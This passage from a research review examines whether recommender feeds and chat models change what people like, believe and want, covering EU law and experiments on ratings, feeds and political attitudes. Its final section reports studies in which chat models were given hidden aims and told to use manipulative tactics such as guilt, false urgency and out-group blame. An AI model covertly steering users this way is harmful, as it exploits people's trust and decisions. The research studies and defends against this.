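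Performative power differs from manipulation because it describes what a platform could do. A company may be able to influence millions of people and never do so. The measure also doesn't depend on how the influence works, so a search engine that puts an accurate health warning first can score as highly as one that promotes its own shop. Hardt and colleagues call performative power a potential for harm and say that any conclusion about actual harm requires further argument.

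An investigator could bring the measure closer to the counterfactual account by letting $z_i$ be users' preferences and allowing only one action, switching to the baseline feed. The formula would then give the average size of the induced shift.

### An illustrative test of the natural-shift definition

The following plan uses invented numbers for illustration. The hypothesis is that a video platform's ranked feed makes new users rate conspiracy videos at least 3 points higher, out of 100, than a chronological feed would.

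1. The researchers recruit 2,145 people who are opening accounts for the first time. The ranked feed may already have changed existing users, so moving them to a chronological feed would partly measure recovery.
2. A lottery puts 715 people in each of three arms: a ranked feed, a chronological feed, and a feed of randomly chosen videos. The researchers name the chronological feed as the natural baseline in advance. The random feed shows how far the answer depends on that choice.
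3. In weeks 0, 6 and 12, participants rate a fixed set of videos in a separate app and choose from a common menu of twenty. The app tells them that their answers won't train any feed. It also asks what they believe about the videos' claims, because a changed belief can look like a changed taste.
4. After week 12, everyone gets the chronological feed. The researchers repeat the measurements one week and four weeks later.
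5. The analysis keeps everyone in the arm that the lottery gave them, including people who stopped using the platform. If the analysis dropped people who quit the chronological feed out of boredom, the arms would no longer be comparable.

The main result is the average change in ratings by week 12 in the ranked arm, minus the average change in the chronological arm. If a fifth of participants stop answering, about 570 remain in each arm, which gives a margin of error of about 2 points under the noise assumptions for four averaged ratings. Three possible results show how to read it:

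| Measured difference | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | −1.6 to 2.6 | Counts against the hypothesis, because the interval excludes 3 |
| 2 points | −0.1 to 4.1 | Settles nothing |
| 6 points | 3.9 to 8.1 | Supports the hypothesis |

The researchers should also compare the spread of ratings, in case the feed attracts some people to the videos and repels others. If a difference is present in week 12 and gone by week 16, the feed shifts preferences only while people use it. The researchers should also check the logs to see how many conspiracy videos each feed showed. If the ranked feed showed no more than the chronological one, a result near zero would show that this feed did not shift preferences, but not that such videos are harmless.

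A clear shift would show that the feed changed its users, but not that it manipulated them. The researchers could add the disclosure test for covertness as a fourth arm of the same study, in which people get the ranked feed with a plain explanation of what it selects for.

### What the EU prohibition would require

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems. It has applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission published guidelines on how to read it two days later. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, in *Prohibited practices*, describes those guidelines as non-binding. They list four conditions that must all hold, and they also require a plausible causal link from the technique to the distorted behaviour and from there to the harm:

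| Element | How the guidelines read it | Evidence needed about Bob's feed |
|---|---|---|
| Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it | Covers both the system's provider and a business that uses it | Records showing that an AI system ranks the videos |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | The system may have learned the technique without any human intending it | Design documents, retraining tests, or a consistent pattern across many users |
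| The technique has the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have | The impact must be substantial, but a likely effect is enough | Internal targets, or a comparison with a baseline, plus tests of what users understood |
| The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Includes physical, psychological and financial harm; severity, duration and the victim's vulnerability all matter | Outcomes compared with a control group, or good scientific grounds for expecting the harm |

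The ban doesn't match any single definition of manipulation. Its third element can be met by either the intent to distort behaviour or the effect of distorting it. The technique doesn't always have to be covert, because the guidelines include techniques that people notice but can't resist. The ban could therefore cover the baby adverts that made Zaire doubt her decision, but only if they were likely to do her significant harm.

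Applying the words "otherwise would not have" requires a counterfactual, but the article doesn't specify a baseline. Under the guidelines, authorities should consider how a technique would affect an average member of the targeted group. If a system tailors its influence so closely to individuals that the average is uninformative, authorities can consider a particular person instead. For a personalized feed, that would mean estimating what a particular user would otherwise have done, which is harder than estimating an average.

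Franklin and colleagues wanted the law to cover distorted preferences as well as behaviour, but the final text still refers only to behaviour. The guidelines partly address their concern by including effects on how people form opinions and beliefs when judging whether a system has impaired a decision, and by allowing for harm that appears later. But the ban still doesn't cover a changed preference that leads to no harmful decision.

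Bob's case therefore depends on what he does next. If he just watches and enjoys the videos, there is probably no significant harm. The guidelines give a music service that infers listeners' moods and recommends matching songs as an example of a system unlikely to harm anyone significantly. If the videos persuade Bob to stop taking his heart medication, the fourth element becomes much easier to establish, though the authority would still have to connect that decision to a prohibited technique.

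Under the guidelines, an authority could rely on an objective assessment based on existing science and on what is known about the system's real-life effects, so it wouldn't need to run a randomized trial. The guidelines also say authorities should interpret the ban narrowly, because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act exempts AI systems that researchers develop and use solely for science, so a laboratory may study how people respond to subliminal messages. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so a team that tried out a new AI ranking system on a live platform would have to comply.

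### Researchers' access to data in late 2026

The EU's Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms and search engines, gives researchers a legal route to some of this evidence. Article 40 requires services with more than 45 million users in the EU to provide data to vetted researchers who study systemic risks, such as effects on elections or on children. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarizes a September talk in which Katrin Weller described this access as helpful but imperfect. The Commission had designated about 25 such services by then.

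In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to that list as a search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as platforms, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT is in the search category because it can search the web and the Act has no category for large AI services. Researchers who want records of ordinary conversations may therefore face a dispute about whether the designation covers those conversations.

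Researchers may also face a dispute about what counts as data. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, finds that neither the Act nor the Commission's detailed rules for Article 40 define "data", and that platforms interpret it as predefined sets of anonymous, aggregated numbers. Monthly totals of conspiracy viewing could show that viewing rose, but not whether people's clicks changed after the feed showed them more conspiracy content. Researchers need each user's sequence of recommendations and responses to test that.

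Access also varies between companies. On 16 July 2026 the Commission accepted a plan from X, formerly Twitter, to meet its duties on transparency and researcher access. *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (Executive Digest, 2026) reports that X has six months to carry out the plan, so the deadline is in January 2027.

Anyone can read the risk assessments and outside audits that large platforms have to publish each year. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes these documents as long, legalistic and hard to understand, and introduces a searchable library of them. An auditor could search the library for what a feed optimizes, the starting point for an incentive diagram, but the companies write the risk assessments themselves.

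Researchers with a right to data still can't change anyone's feed, so they need the company's cooperation to run a holdout. They could instead request records of experiments that the company has already run, including which users received which feed. Because those feeds were assigned at random, researchers could then survey the same users to test whether the groups' preferences still differed. A platform that counts only aggregated numbers as data would probably refuse the request.

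## Do recommender systems change what people like and believe?

Experiments with people show that recommendations can change the ratings they give, the prices they offer and some of their political views. It is less clear that recommendations change tastes. People can change how they rate things and what they buy or watch because they have new beliefs or different options, and few experiments have checked what people want after the influence ends.

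### Predicted ratings

Streaming services and shops often show customers a prediction of how much they will like something. *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2011) tested whether a false prediction changes people's own ratings. In the first experiment, 206 people watched an episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it out of 5 stars. Most saw an invented prediction, either before or after the episode. The researchers told some people that the system was still in early development.

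| Prediction that viewers saw | Average rating they gave |
|---|---|
| 4.5 stars, before watching | 3.48 |
| 4.5 stars, after watching | 3.43 |
| None | 3.22 |
| 1.5 stars, after watching | 2.88 |
| 1.5 stars, before watching | 2.78 |
| 4.5 stars, before watching, from an unfinished system | 3.08 |
| 1.5 stars, before watching, from an unfinished system | 2.83 |

Among people who saw the predicted rating before giving their own, those shown 4.5 stars gave ratings 0.70 stars higher than those shown 1.5. The difference is about 0.7 standard deviations, a fairly large effect for showing people a single number.

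The people who saw the prediction after watching the episode are more informative about what changed, because the number can't have affected how much they enjoyed it at the time. The gap in ratings between high and low predictions was still 0.55 stars, which the researchers could not distinguish from the 0.70 in the other groups. They conclude that the prediction probably affects people while they are deciding on a rating. If so, viewers who saw "4.5" gave higher ratings than those who saw "1.5" without having enjoyed the episode more.

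People may also treat the prediction as information. When the researchers described the system as unfinished, the gap in ratings between people shown high and low predictions fell from 0.70 to 0.25 stars, which is too small to distinguish from chance. With about 30 people in each group, the fall itself could also be chance. The later journal article, *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), nevertheless concludes that the effect depends on how reliable people think the system is. A viewer who trusts the system might reason that it knows her taste and that she must have missed something in the episode. Her belief about the show would then change along with her rating.

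In the second experiment, a working recommender chose an unseen show for each of 197 people and predicted how they would rate it. The researchers showed some people the real prediction, others a prediction 1.5 stars too high or too low, and others no prediction. People who saw the inflated number rated their show 0.52 stars higher, relative to the real prediction, than people who saw the deflated one. Those who saw the real prediction gave almost the same ratings as those who saw none, because an accurate prediction is already close to the rating people would have given without it.

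The third experiment used jokes so that Adomavicius and colleagues could test each of 61 people many times. Each person rated 50 jokes and then read 40 more, each with a predicted rating. The researchers raised or lowered 30 of those predictions by 0.5 to 1.5 stars. For each star they added or subtracted, people's ratings moved about 0.35 stars in the same direction on average. The correlation between the adjustment and a person's ratings averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87 across people, so some hardly responded or even moved the other way.

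In all three experiments, people gave their ratings within minutes of watching or reading. Nobody rated the sitcom again a week later or chose between its next episode and something else, so the results show a change in ratings and perhaps in beliefs, but not a lasting change in taste. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) compared different ways of displaying predictions and found that part of the effect comes from using the same scale for the prediction and the answer. In that part, people seem to be copying the number rather than enjoying the show more. But this doesn't account for the whole effect, and if people construct their preferences only when someone asks, they may have no separate "real" liking that the prediction left unchanged.

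A false rating can still affect what people watch later. Suppose Bob would give a video 3 stars if he saw no prediction, but the system wrongly predicts 4.5. If the prediction sways him as much as it swayed the average person in the joke experiment, he will give the video about 3.5. The platform will record an error of 1 star instead of 1.5, so its prediction will look more accurate than it was. It will also store the 3.5 as evidence of his taste and may show him more videos of the same kind.

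### What people will pay for a song

*Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay* reports three experiments in which participants saw personalized recommendations for digital songs and then said how much they would pay for them. Because they answered in money, they couldn't simply copy the star rating. One experiment used random star ratings, and another added errors to a real system's recommendations. Both changed what people would pay. According to Carlson School's *How Virtual Recommendations Shape Your Music Preferences* (2015), each extra star raised that amount by 10–15%.

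According to an account of the research that Low (2018) reposted, the three experiments involved only 169 college students in total, and participants believed the random stars were based on their own past preferences. That belief makes their behaviour fairly reasonable. If a system that knows your taste gives an unfamiliar song five stars, the song is probably worth more to you than you would otherwise have guessed.

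The remaining experiment tested whether uncertainty about how the song sounds explains the effect, by making everyone listen to a sample before naming a price. The recommendations still affected the price, so this uncertainty can't be the whole reason, although a listener might still expect to like a highly rated song more after hearing it again. The reposted account suggests that people start considering whether they should like a song instead of whether they do.

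The price people offer for a song is also an imperfect measure of taste. A star rating could change the offer without changing how much they like the song, in the way that social security numbers changed what students offered for a keyboard. A more convincing test would give people the songs for a month, hide the ratings, and compare how often they played each one.

### Sales and viewing on live platforms

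Field experiments can follow far more people for longer, but platforms mostly record what people buy and view. Wan, Kumar and Li (2023), in *How do recommendations help consumer search products*, ran a randomized field experiment on product recommendations and described three ways they can help shoppers: by showing them products they value more, making the website easier to navigate, or exposing them to more product information. Any of these could raise sales without changing customers' tastes, so a rise in sales after a shop adds recommendations is little evidence about whether those tastes have changed.

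A much larger experiment shows how hard it is to separate a change in people from a change in the feed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, whose users spent about 1.8 hours a day on the app. For a week in spring 2022, the platform used short clips to try to get people to go to bed. In the clips, 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and time to sleep. The platform ranked these clips higher between 1 and 5 a.m. in the feeds of a randomly chosen 10% of users, until each user had received one.

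Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the campaign group with 100,000 from the control group. During the campaign week, the campaign group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more time overall. Only 18.5% of the campaign group received a reminder, a single clip of under thirty seconds, compared with 2.3% of the control group. The implied effect on people who received one because of the campaign is therefore much larger, an estimated 93% increase in late-night use.

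After the campaign ended, late-night use in the campaign group remained between about 3.6% and 6.9% higher for the next eight weeks. Overall use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks before the difference faded.

Luo and colleagues argue that the campaign changed the recommender rather than users' tastes. They say the platform had been showing some people too few celebrity videos to detect that they enjoyed them. The reminder clip gave the system new evidence, and the system updated the rest of the feed. Over the following eight weeks, games made up a 3.9% larger share of the campaign group's recommendations than of the control group's, and books a 2.4% smaller share. The categories that gained most tended to be those that celebrity fans had been seeing before the campaign.

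These changes in the recommendations were small. Games' share rose by 3.9% in relative terms, from 3.92% of recommendations to about 4.1%. Celebrity entertainment's share rose by only 0.6% in relative terms after the campaign, which is odd if the system had mainly learned that users like celebrities. Luo and colleagues also predicted the largest updates among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates are in the predicted direction, but the differences between the groups are not statistically significant.

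People in the campaign group also became more likely to watch the videos the feed offered them, in almost every category. Luo and colleagues think the system had become better at picking individual videos within each category, but the same result could appear if people had become keener on watching. The platform didn't show both groups the same videos, which would have been necessary to tell these explanations apart.

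Habit is another possible explanation. People who stay up scrolling for a few nights may find it harder to fall asleep early the next week, and they may watch more games and anime at 2 a.m. than at lunchtime. The feed would then adapt to their late-night viewing. Luo and colleagues reply that habit would repeat existing viewing patterns, not reshape the feed across 38 categories, but a change in when people are awake could plausibly reshape it. The researchers also note that viewing of live streams, which a separate part of the app handles, didn't change. That counts against a general increase in attachment to the platform, but it doesn't rule out a new habit of late-night scrolling.

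The experiment therefore provides good evidence that a small intervention changed both viewing and recommendations for weeks, but much weaker evidence that it changed users' tastes. If Luo and colleagues are right, users already liked the videos that sustained these changes, and the system had merely found them.

### Switching a political feed off

Political experiments usually include a survey outside the feed, so they can measure attitudes directly. Until recently, most found that feed algorithms had little effect on those attitudes.

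The largest test took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta, which owns both. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) studied more than 40,000 consenting users and randomly moved some of them from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. Those with the chronological feed used the platforms less and saw a different amount of political content, but their political attitudes and polarization didn't detectably change.

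Other studies had similar results. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of Google's search engine and YouTube that found little evidence of "filter bubbles", in which a system mostly shows people content they already agree with. Related studies on Meta's platforms found that people saw a lot of like-minded content, but it had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

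In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (*PNAS*, 2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues created filter bubbles on a website that looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, they gave some participants politically balanced recommendations and others slanted ones. The slanted recommendations had only limited effects on people's views about policy.

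These experiments are useful because they separate what a feed offers from what a viewer chooses. They are evidence against the claim that a short run of slanted recommendations will radicalize an ordinary viewer. But a short session leaves little time for the system to learn a viewer's weaknesses or for the viewer to build up a list of favourite channels. Liu and colleagues also warn that academic experiments of a practical size can miss small effects.

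### Switching X's algorithm on

In 2023, X let its users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from the accounts they followed. This let Gauthier and colleagues run an experiment without the company's help. They recruited active US users through the polling firm YouGov, asked which feed each person normally used, and randomly assigned everyone to one of the two. They paid participants a few dollars to stay on their assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer. Of the participants, 4,965 completed the final survey.

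About three-quarters of these people had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default. For them, the experiment tested what happens when someone switches the algorithm off. The other 1,206 had been using the chronological feed, and for them it tested what happens when someone switches the algorithm on. The effects on political views all come from this smaller group:

| Measure | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to algorithm | Effect of switching on, in points (95% interval) | Effect of switching off, in points |
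|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of policy priorities that Republicans consider important | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
| Uses X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6 |

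The intervals are wide, so the true effect on policy priorities could be anywhere from under one point to nearly nine. Gauthier and colleagues asked about many topics, so some differences could also have arisen by chance. To address this, they combined all the questions about policies and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.21.

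The algorithm didn't change which party people identified with, or how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than towards the other. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these attitudes are too rigid to move much in seven weeks. The Meta study also found no effect on polarization. The two experiments' results differ on narrower questions about policy and current events, where people may not have a firm view before seeing the subject in their feed.

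Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of the political measures. The group of 3,759 people was large enough that the researchers would very probably have seen an effect if switching off had undone the effects of switching on.

The results for policy priorities come closest to a change in preferences, because people ranked what they wanted politicians to deal with. But a change in beliefs could also explain these results. Someone who sees more posts about crime may conclude that crime is rising and move it up the list, while caring about safety exactly as much as before. The question about Trump, whether the investigations undermined democracy and the rule of law, mixes beliefs and values even more. The survey didn't include questions that would separate these explanations. The effect also seems to come from Republicans and independents, with little movement among Democrats.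 That would fit a feed that strengthens views people already lean towards, though the sample is too small to compare the groups reliably.

Most participants reported their own compliance, and about 85% said they had kept to the assigned feed always or most of the time. The main results compare all participants by assigned feed, so people who ignored the instructions probably made the effects look slightly smaller. About 22% of those who started the study didn't complete the final survey. Dropout was nearly equal for the two assigned feeds, and further checks suggested that it didn't explain the results.

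### How followed accounts can hide an effect

Gauthier and colleagues asked volunteers to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each version of their feed, chronological and algorithmic. Posts from news organizations made up 26.7% of the chronological feeds but only 11.3% of the algorithmic ones. The share of posts from political activists was higher in the algorithmic feeds (27.3%, compared with 21.5%), as was the share of conservative posts (17.1%, compared with 14.6%). Liberal posts were more common than conservative ones in the chronological feeds, and their share was only about one point higher in the algorithmic feeds.

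People who switched to the algorithm then began to follow some of the accounts it showed them. Among those who let the researchers see whom they followed, 11.7% of people who had switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. People who switched also followed more activists, and the increase came entirely from conservative activists. Switching the algorithm off didn't lead people to unfollow anyone in particular.

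A chronological feed on X consists of posts from the accounts a person follows. If the algorithm has led someone to follow five activists, that person will keep seeing the activists' posts after turning the algorithm off. Gauthier and colleagues examined participants' chronological feeds at the end of their experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm than for people who had never switched to it.

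A study that only switches a ranked feed off can miss changes the feed has already caused. Suppose several years of ranked posts have moved Bob's support for a policy from 40 to 46 out of 100, and he has started following a dozen activist accounts in that time. Researchers then randomly give half of all people like Bob a chronological feed. The activists still appear in it, so seven weeks later both halves are still near 46. The researchers correctly report that switching the feed off made no difference, but their result doesn't include the 6 points by which the feed had already moved everyone in the study.

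This may explain why the Meta study found no effect on attitudes, but the X experiment can't prove it. The Meta study ran on Facebook and Instagram during an election autumn, while the X experiment ran in an ordinary summer. It also isn't certain that followed accounts explain the result on X. Gauthier and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to follow activists, and only a few percent of participants started following a conservative account because of the switch. People might instead keep their political views once they have formed them, whoever they follow.

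No one in the experiment switched the algorithm on for seven weeks and then off again. The claim that the algorithm's effects persist therefore rests on comparing different people, those who had chosen the chronological feed and those who had kept the default. The first group was slightly older, more educated and more interested in news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for these differences and the results held, but they acknowledge that the groups could differ in ways they didn't measure, such as a desire for control. A follow-up survey after a month back on the chronological feed would have tested persistence directly.

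Experiments that remove the whole platform avoid the problem of followed accounts, because participants stop seeing those accounts' posts. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarized. In another, during the 2020 election, deactivation reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, though the effect missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. But these studies can't isolate the effect of ranking, since people who leave Facebook also lose their friends' posts, their groups and a way to spend their time.

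The X results are a strong reason to recruit people who are just opening accounts, as the illustrative test of the natural-shift definition does. Studies of long-time users can still show whether switching the feed off now would help.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

X's algorithm did not change how people felt about the opposing party, but a feed designed to change those feelings can. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) used a browser extension to reorder posts on X for 1,256 people during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. For ten days, the extension moved these posts down in some people's feeds and up in others'.

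After ten days of reordered posts, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt warmer towards the opposing party, and people who saw more felt colder. The shifts were a little over 2 points on a 100-point scale, with no detectable difference between Democrats and Republicans. That is a noticeable effect for ten days, but it is a change in attitude and need not alter what anyone wants from a government.

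This is consistent with the finding on X's own algorithm, because the two experiments compared different feeds. Gauthier and colleagues compared X's real ranking with a chronological one, and the two feeds differed in many ways, including how much entertainment and news they contained. Piccardi and colleagues changed the position of one kind of post and left the rest of the ranking alone. Their result shows that ranking can affect hostility between parties, but researchers have to test a platform's usual ranking to learn whether it does so.

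### What these experiments measure

All of these experiments estimate induced shifts in ratings, prices, viewing or attitudes, so they are mainly relevant to the counterfactual account. The X experiment estimates how much its users' political views differed from what they would have been on a chronological feed. The size of the shift depends on the baseline, as with Ellen's maths app, and a chronological feed is a doubtful stand-in for natural development on a platform where an algorithm has already influenced whom people follow.

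The experiments provide little evidence about incentives. People who switched to X's algorithm changed their opinions and kept using the site, as one would expect if changing opinions were profitable. But the algorithm also showed them more entertainment and posts with nearly five times as many likes, which could have kept them on the site whether or not their opinions changed. To establish an instrumental control incentive, researchers would need to show that the change in opinions itself increases use of X.

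These studies provide even less evidence about intent. X's algorithm may have favoured conservative posts because they attracted more engagement, because the company wanted to promote them, or for some other reason, and comparing two feeds can't show which. An earlier study that Gauthier and colleagues cite found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company. In the experiments with sitcoms and jokes, the researchers chose the false predictions themselves, so the results can't show that any recommender has learned to inflate ratings. The 2013 article has "manipulate" in its title, but it shows only that people are open to this kind of influence, not that a deployed system exploits it. The sleep campaign illustrates the risk of inferring a purpose from an effect, since its stated purpose was to get people off the app.

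None of the experiments tested whether people would accept how the system had changed them. Participants on X knew which feed they were using, but the researchers didn't test whether telling a random group of them that it favoured conservative posts would shrink the effect. The researchers did measure life satisfaction, and the feed made no difference to it. But someone who is as satisfied with life as before could still learn what the feed had shown them and object to having changed their mind about a war.

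## Do conversations with language models change what people want?

Researchers who study a feed can rarely establish what the company wants its ranking to achieve, but in experiments with chat models they can set the aim themselves. They might tell one model to push a risky investment and another to help the customer, then compare what people believe and choose afterwards. Such experiments have repeatedly changed people's answers and decisions by the end of one conversation. It is much less clear that they change what people want, because a change in belief alone could also change the answers to most of the questions asked.

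### Nine experiments at Google DeepMind

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants first gave their position on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read a set of information cards, and the rest had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google chat model.

The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. Under "explicit steering", they also told it to use particular manipulative tactics. Under "non-explicit steering", they left out the tactics and told it not to deceive people or invent facts. The cards also favoured one side, so the experiments measure how much more a conversation moves people than one-sided reading does, not how much it moves them compared with no influence.

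Each subject had its own task:

- In the policy experiments, people considered a national policy, such as a reform of India's farm subsidies. They could then sign a petition and donate part of their bonus (up to $3 in the US) to a campaign group that the researchers had invented.
- In finance, they divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in their own currency, between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a small extra bonus on their chosen split.
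- In health, they compared two invented supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation. They could then ask to see a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a few days' supply.

A view counted as "strengthened" if someone who was neutral or already leaned the model's way moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale. It counted as "flipped" if someone who started on the other side crossed the midpoint. The percentages below come from the researchers' counts:

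| Outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: view flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: signed a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: view strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: view flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
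| Finance: staked the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: view strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: view flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

In policy, both versions of the model did significantly better than the cards on every outcome except donations. In finance, the only exception was requests for an adviser, and the effects on people's views were the largest in the study.

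The results for health were different, with explicit steering flipping more people than the cards did but non-explicit steering strengthening fewer people's views (50% against 58%). The latter difference is barely statistically significant. Neither kind of steering detectably changed what people did.

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), DeepMind's summary of the research, reports that the model was least effective on health. This is true relative to the cards, but the health cards were unusually persuasive. They strengthened 58% of views, compared with 17% in finance, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from people who had tried the supplements. Under non-explicit steering, participants also rated the model's helpfulness at 2.7 out of 5 on health, compared with 3.9 in finance. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's built-in caution about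 medical topics made it stick closely to its instructions and repeat itself. So the health results don't show that people are hard to influence about their health.

Responses in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, people in India were more likely to act but less likely to strengthen their views, so neither measure reliably predicts the other. These comparisons combine people who talked to the model with people who read cards, so the differences may reflect how people in each country answer surveys and spend bonuses rather than how they respond to AI.

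### Manipulative tactics and changed minds

Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative tactics only in the policy conversations. A second language model checked each reply for eight of them, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, pressure to conform, and blaming an out-group. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. These figures are approximate because the checker classified 95% of clear examples correctly but matched human labels on only 57% of difficult ones.

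In policy, the two versions had nearly the same effect on all four outcomes. If these tactics were the main thing changing people's minds, explicit steering should have worked much better. Explicit steering had a larger effect on some views in finance and health, but the researchers didn't count tactics there. The instruction to manipulate may also have changed other things about the conversation, such as how hard the model pushed.

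People were less likely to shift in the direction the model was pushing in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. A model may try guilt only after someone has resisted its other arguments, so this doesn't show that guilt backfires. Akbulut and colleagues also didn't correct these results for the number of comparisons they made.

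The measured effect, "persuasive efficacy", includes rational persuasion too. Even under explicit steering, about 70% of replies contained none of the eight tactics. People count the same whether they came to support the subsidy reform because they learned from the model how middlemen divert cheap fertilizer or because its replies made them feel guilty. To isolate the effect of manipulation, researchers could randomize the tactics, for example by giving two groups the same arguments and adding appeals to guilt for only one.

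*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) also found that signs of manipulation in the text did not predict its effect. In the study, 1,035 people in the US and the UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conditions, the model had a hidden aim, either harmful or prosocial. If someone said they were lonely, for instance, the harmful aim might be to make them depend on the chatbot, and the prosocial aim to support them without taking over their decisions. Before and after the conversation, people rated a related statement, such as "AI can provide emotional or mental health support", from 0 to 100.

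Shen and colleagues then scored the conversations with four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. None of the scores tracked how far people's beliefs moved. One reason may be that the methods score only what the model wrote, while the effect also depends on the reader. For example, a very manipulative reply can't move someone who already fully agrees with it. The researchers also measured the size of each shift regardless of direction, so a shift away from the advice counted as much as an equal shift toward it.

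The shifts were partly predictable, however. When Shen and colleagues asked language models to predict them directly, the predictions correlated moderately with the real shifts, at about 0.3 to 0.5. Some models consistently overestimated the shifts, and others underestimated them. A company could use such predictions to look for influential conversations, but it would still need to decide which of them were manipulative, and the answer depends on the definition. For example, under the hidden-influence account, a concealed prosocial aim that exploits someone's loneliness is manipulative even if it does them good, whereas a definition that requires harm would exclude it.

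A 2025 study by Sabour and colleagues tested financial and emotional decisions. According to Shen and colleagues, people who talked to agents with hidden manipulative aims shifted towards harmful options. A hidden aim alone worked nearly as well as one combined with explicit psychological strategies, much as in DeepMind's policy experiments. A rule that bans only particular tactics could therefore miss much of the influence, because a company could change what customers buy by telling the model which product to favour, without instructing it to use any of those tactics.

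### What makes a chat model persuasive?

Tactics probably matter so little partly because models can persuade people by giving them a lot of information. Akbulut and colleagues describe large experiments on political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in which a model's persuasiveness depended mainly on how many facts its replies contained. Tailoring the message to the person had only a small effect, and model size was not the main factor either. Lin and colleagues (2025) also found that AI agents persuaded voters in the US, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

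This looks more like rational persuasion than manipulation, but an agent selling a fund can list the fund's ten best years and leave out the rest. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to check whether the facts were true and whether the model left out anything that would have changed the person's decision.

Evidence on whether personalization makes messages more persuasive is mixed. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than generic ones, and suggest that studies may disagree partly because they personalize messages in different ways. This matters for manipulation because some people fear that a system could learn each user's weaknesses. The large political experiments suggest that a model can persuade people without knowing those weaknesses.

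### Revealing the hidden aim

Two experiments from 2026 ran the disclosure test for covertness on chat models, warning people during the conversation.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from a model with a harmful hidden aim. Some of them used an interface called DISARM, which identified manipulative tactics in the replies and explained how they might work and what hidden aim they might serve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's aim than the beliefs of people who didn't see these disclosures. They also judged the advice more biased and the model less ethical and less reliable.

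This is good evidence that the influence was weaker once people could see it, but awareness may not fully explain the difference. DISARM also tells people how the hidden aim could harm them, which is an argument against following the advice. Researchers could test this by giving a third group the same argument without revealing that the model had an aim. If that group's beliefs moved just as little, the argument would be enough to explain the result. People may also report less change after a warning because they don't want to look gullible.

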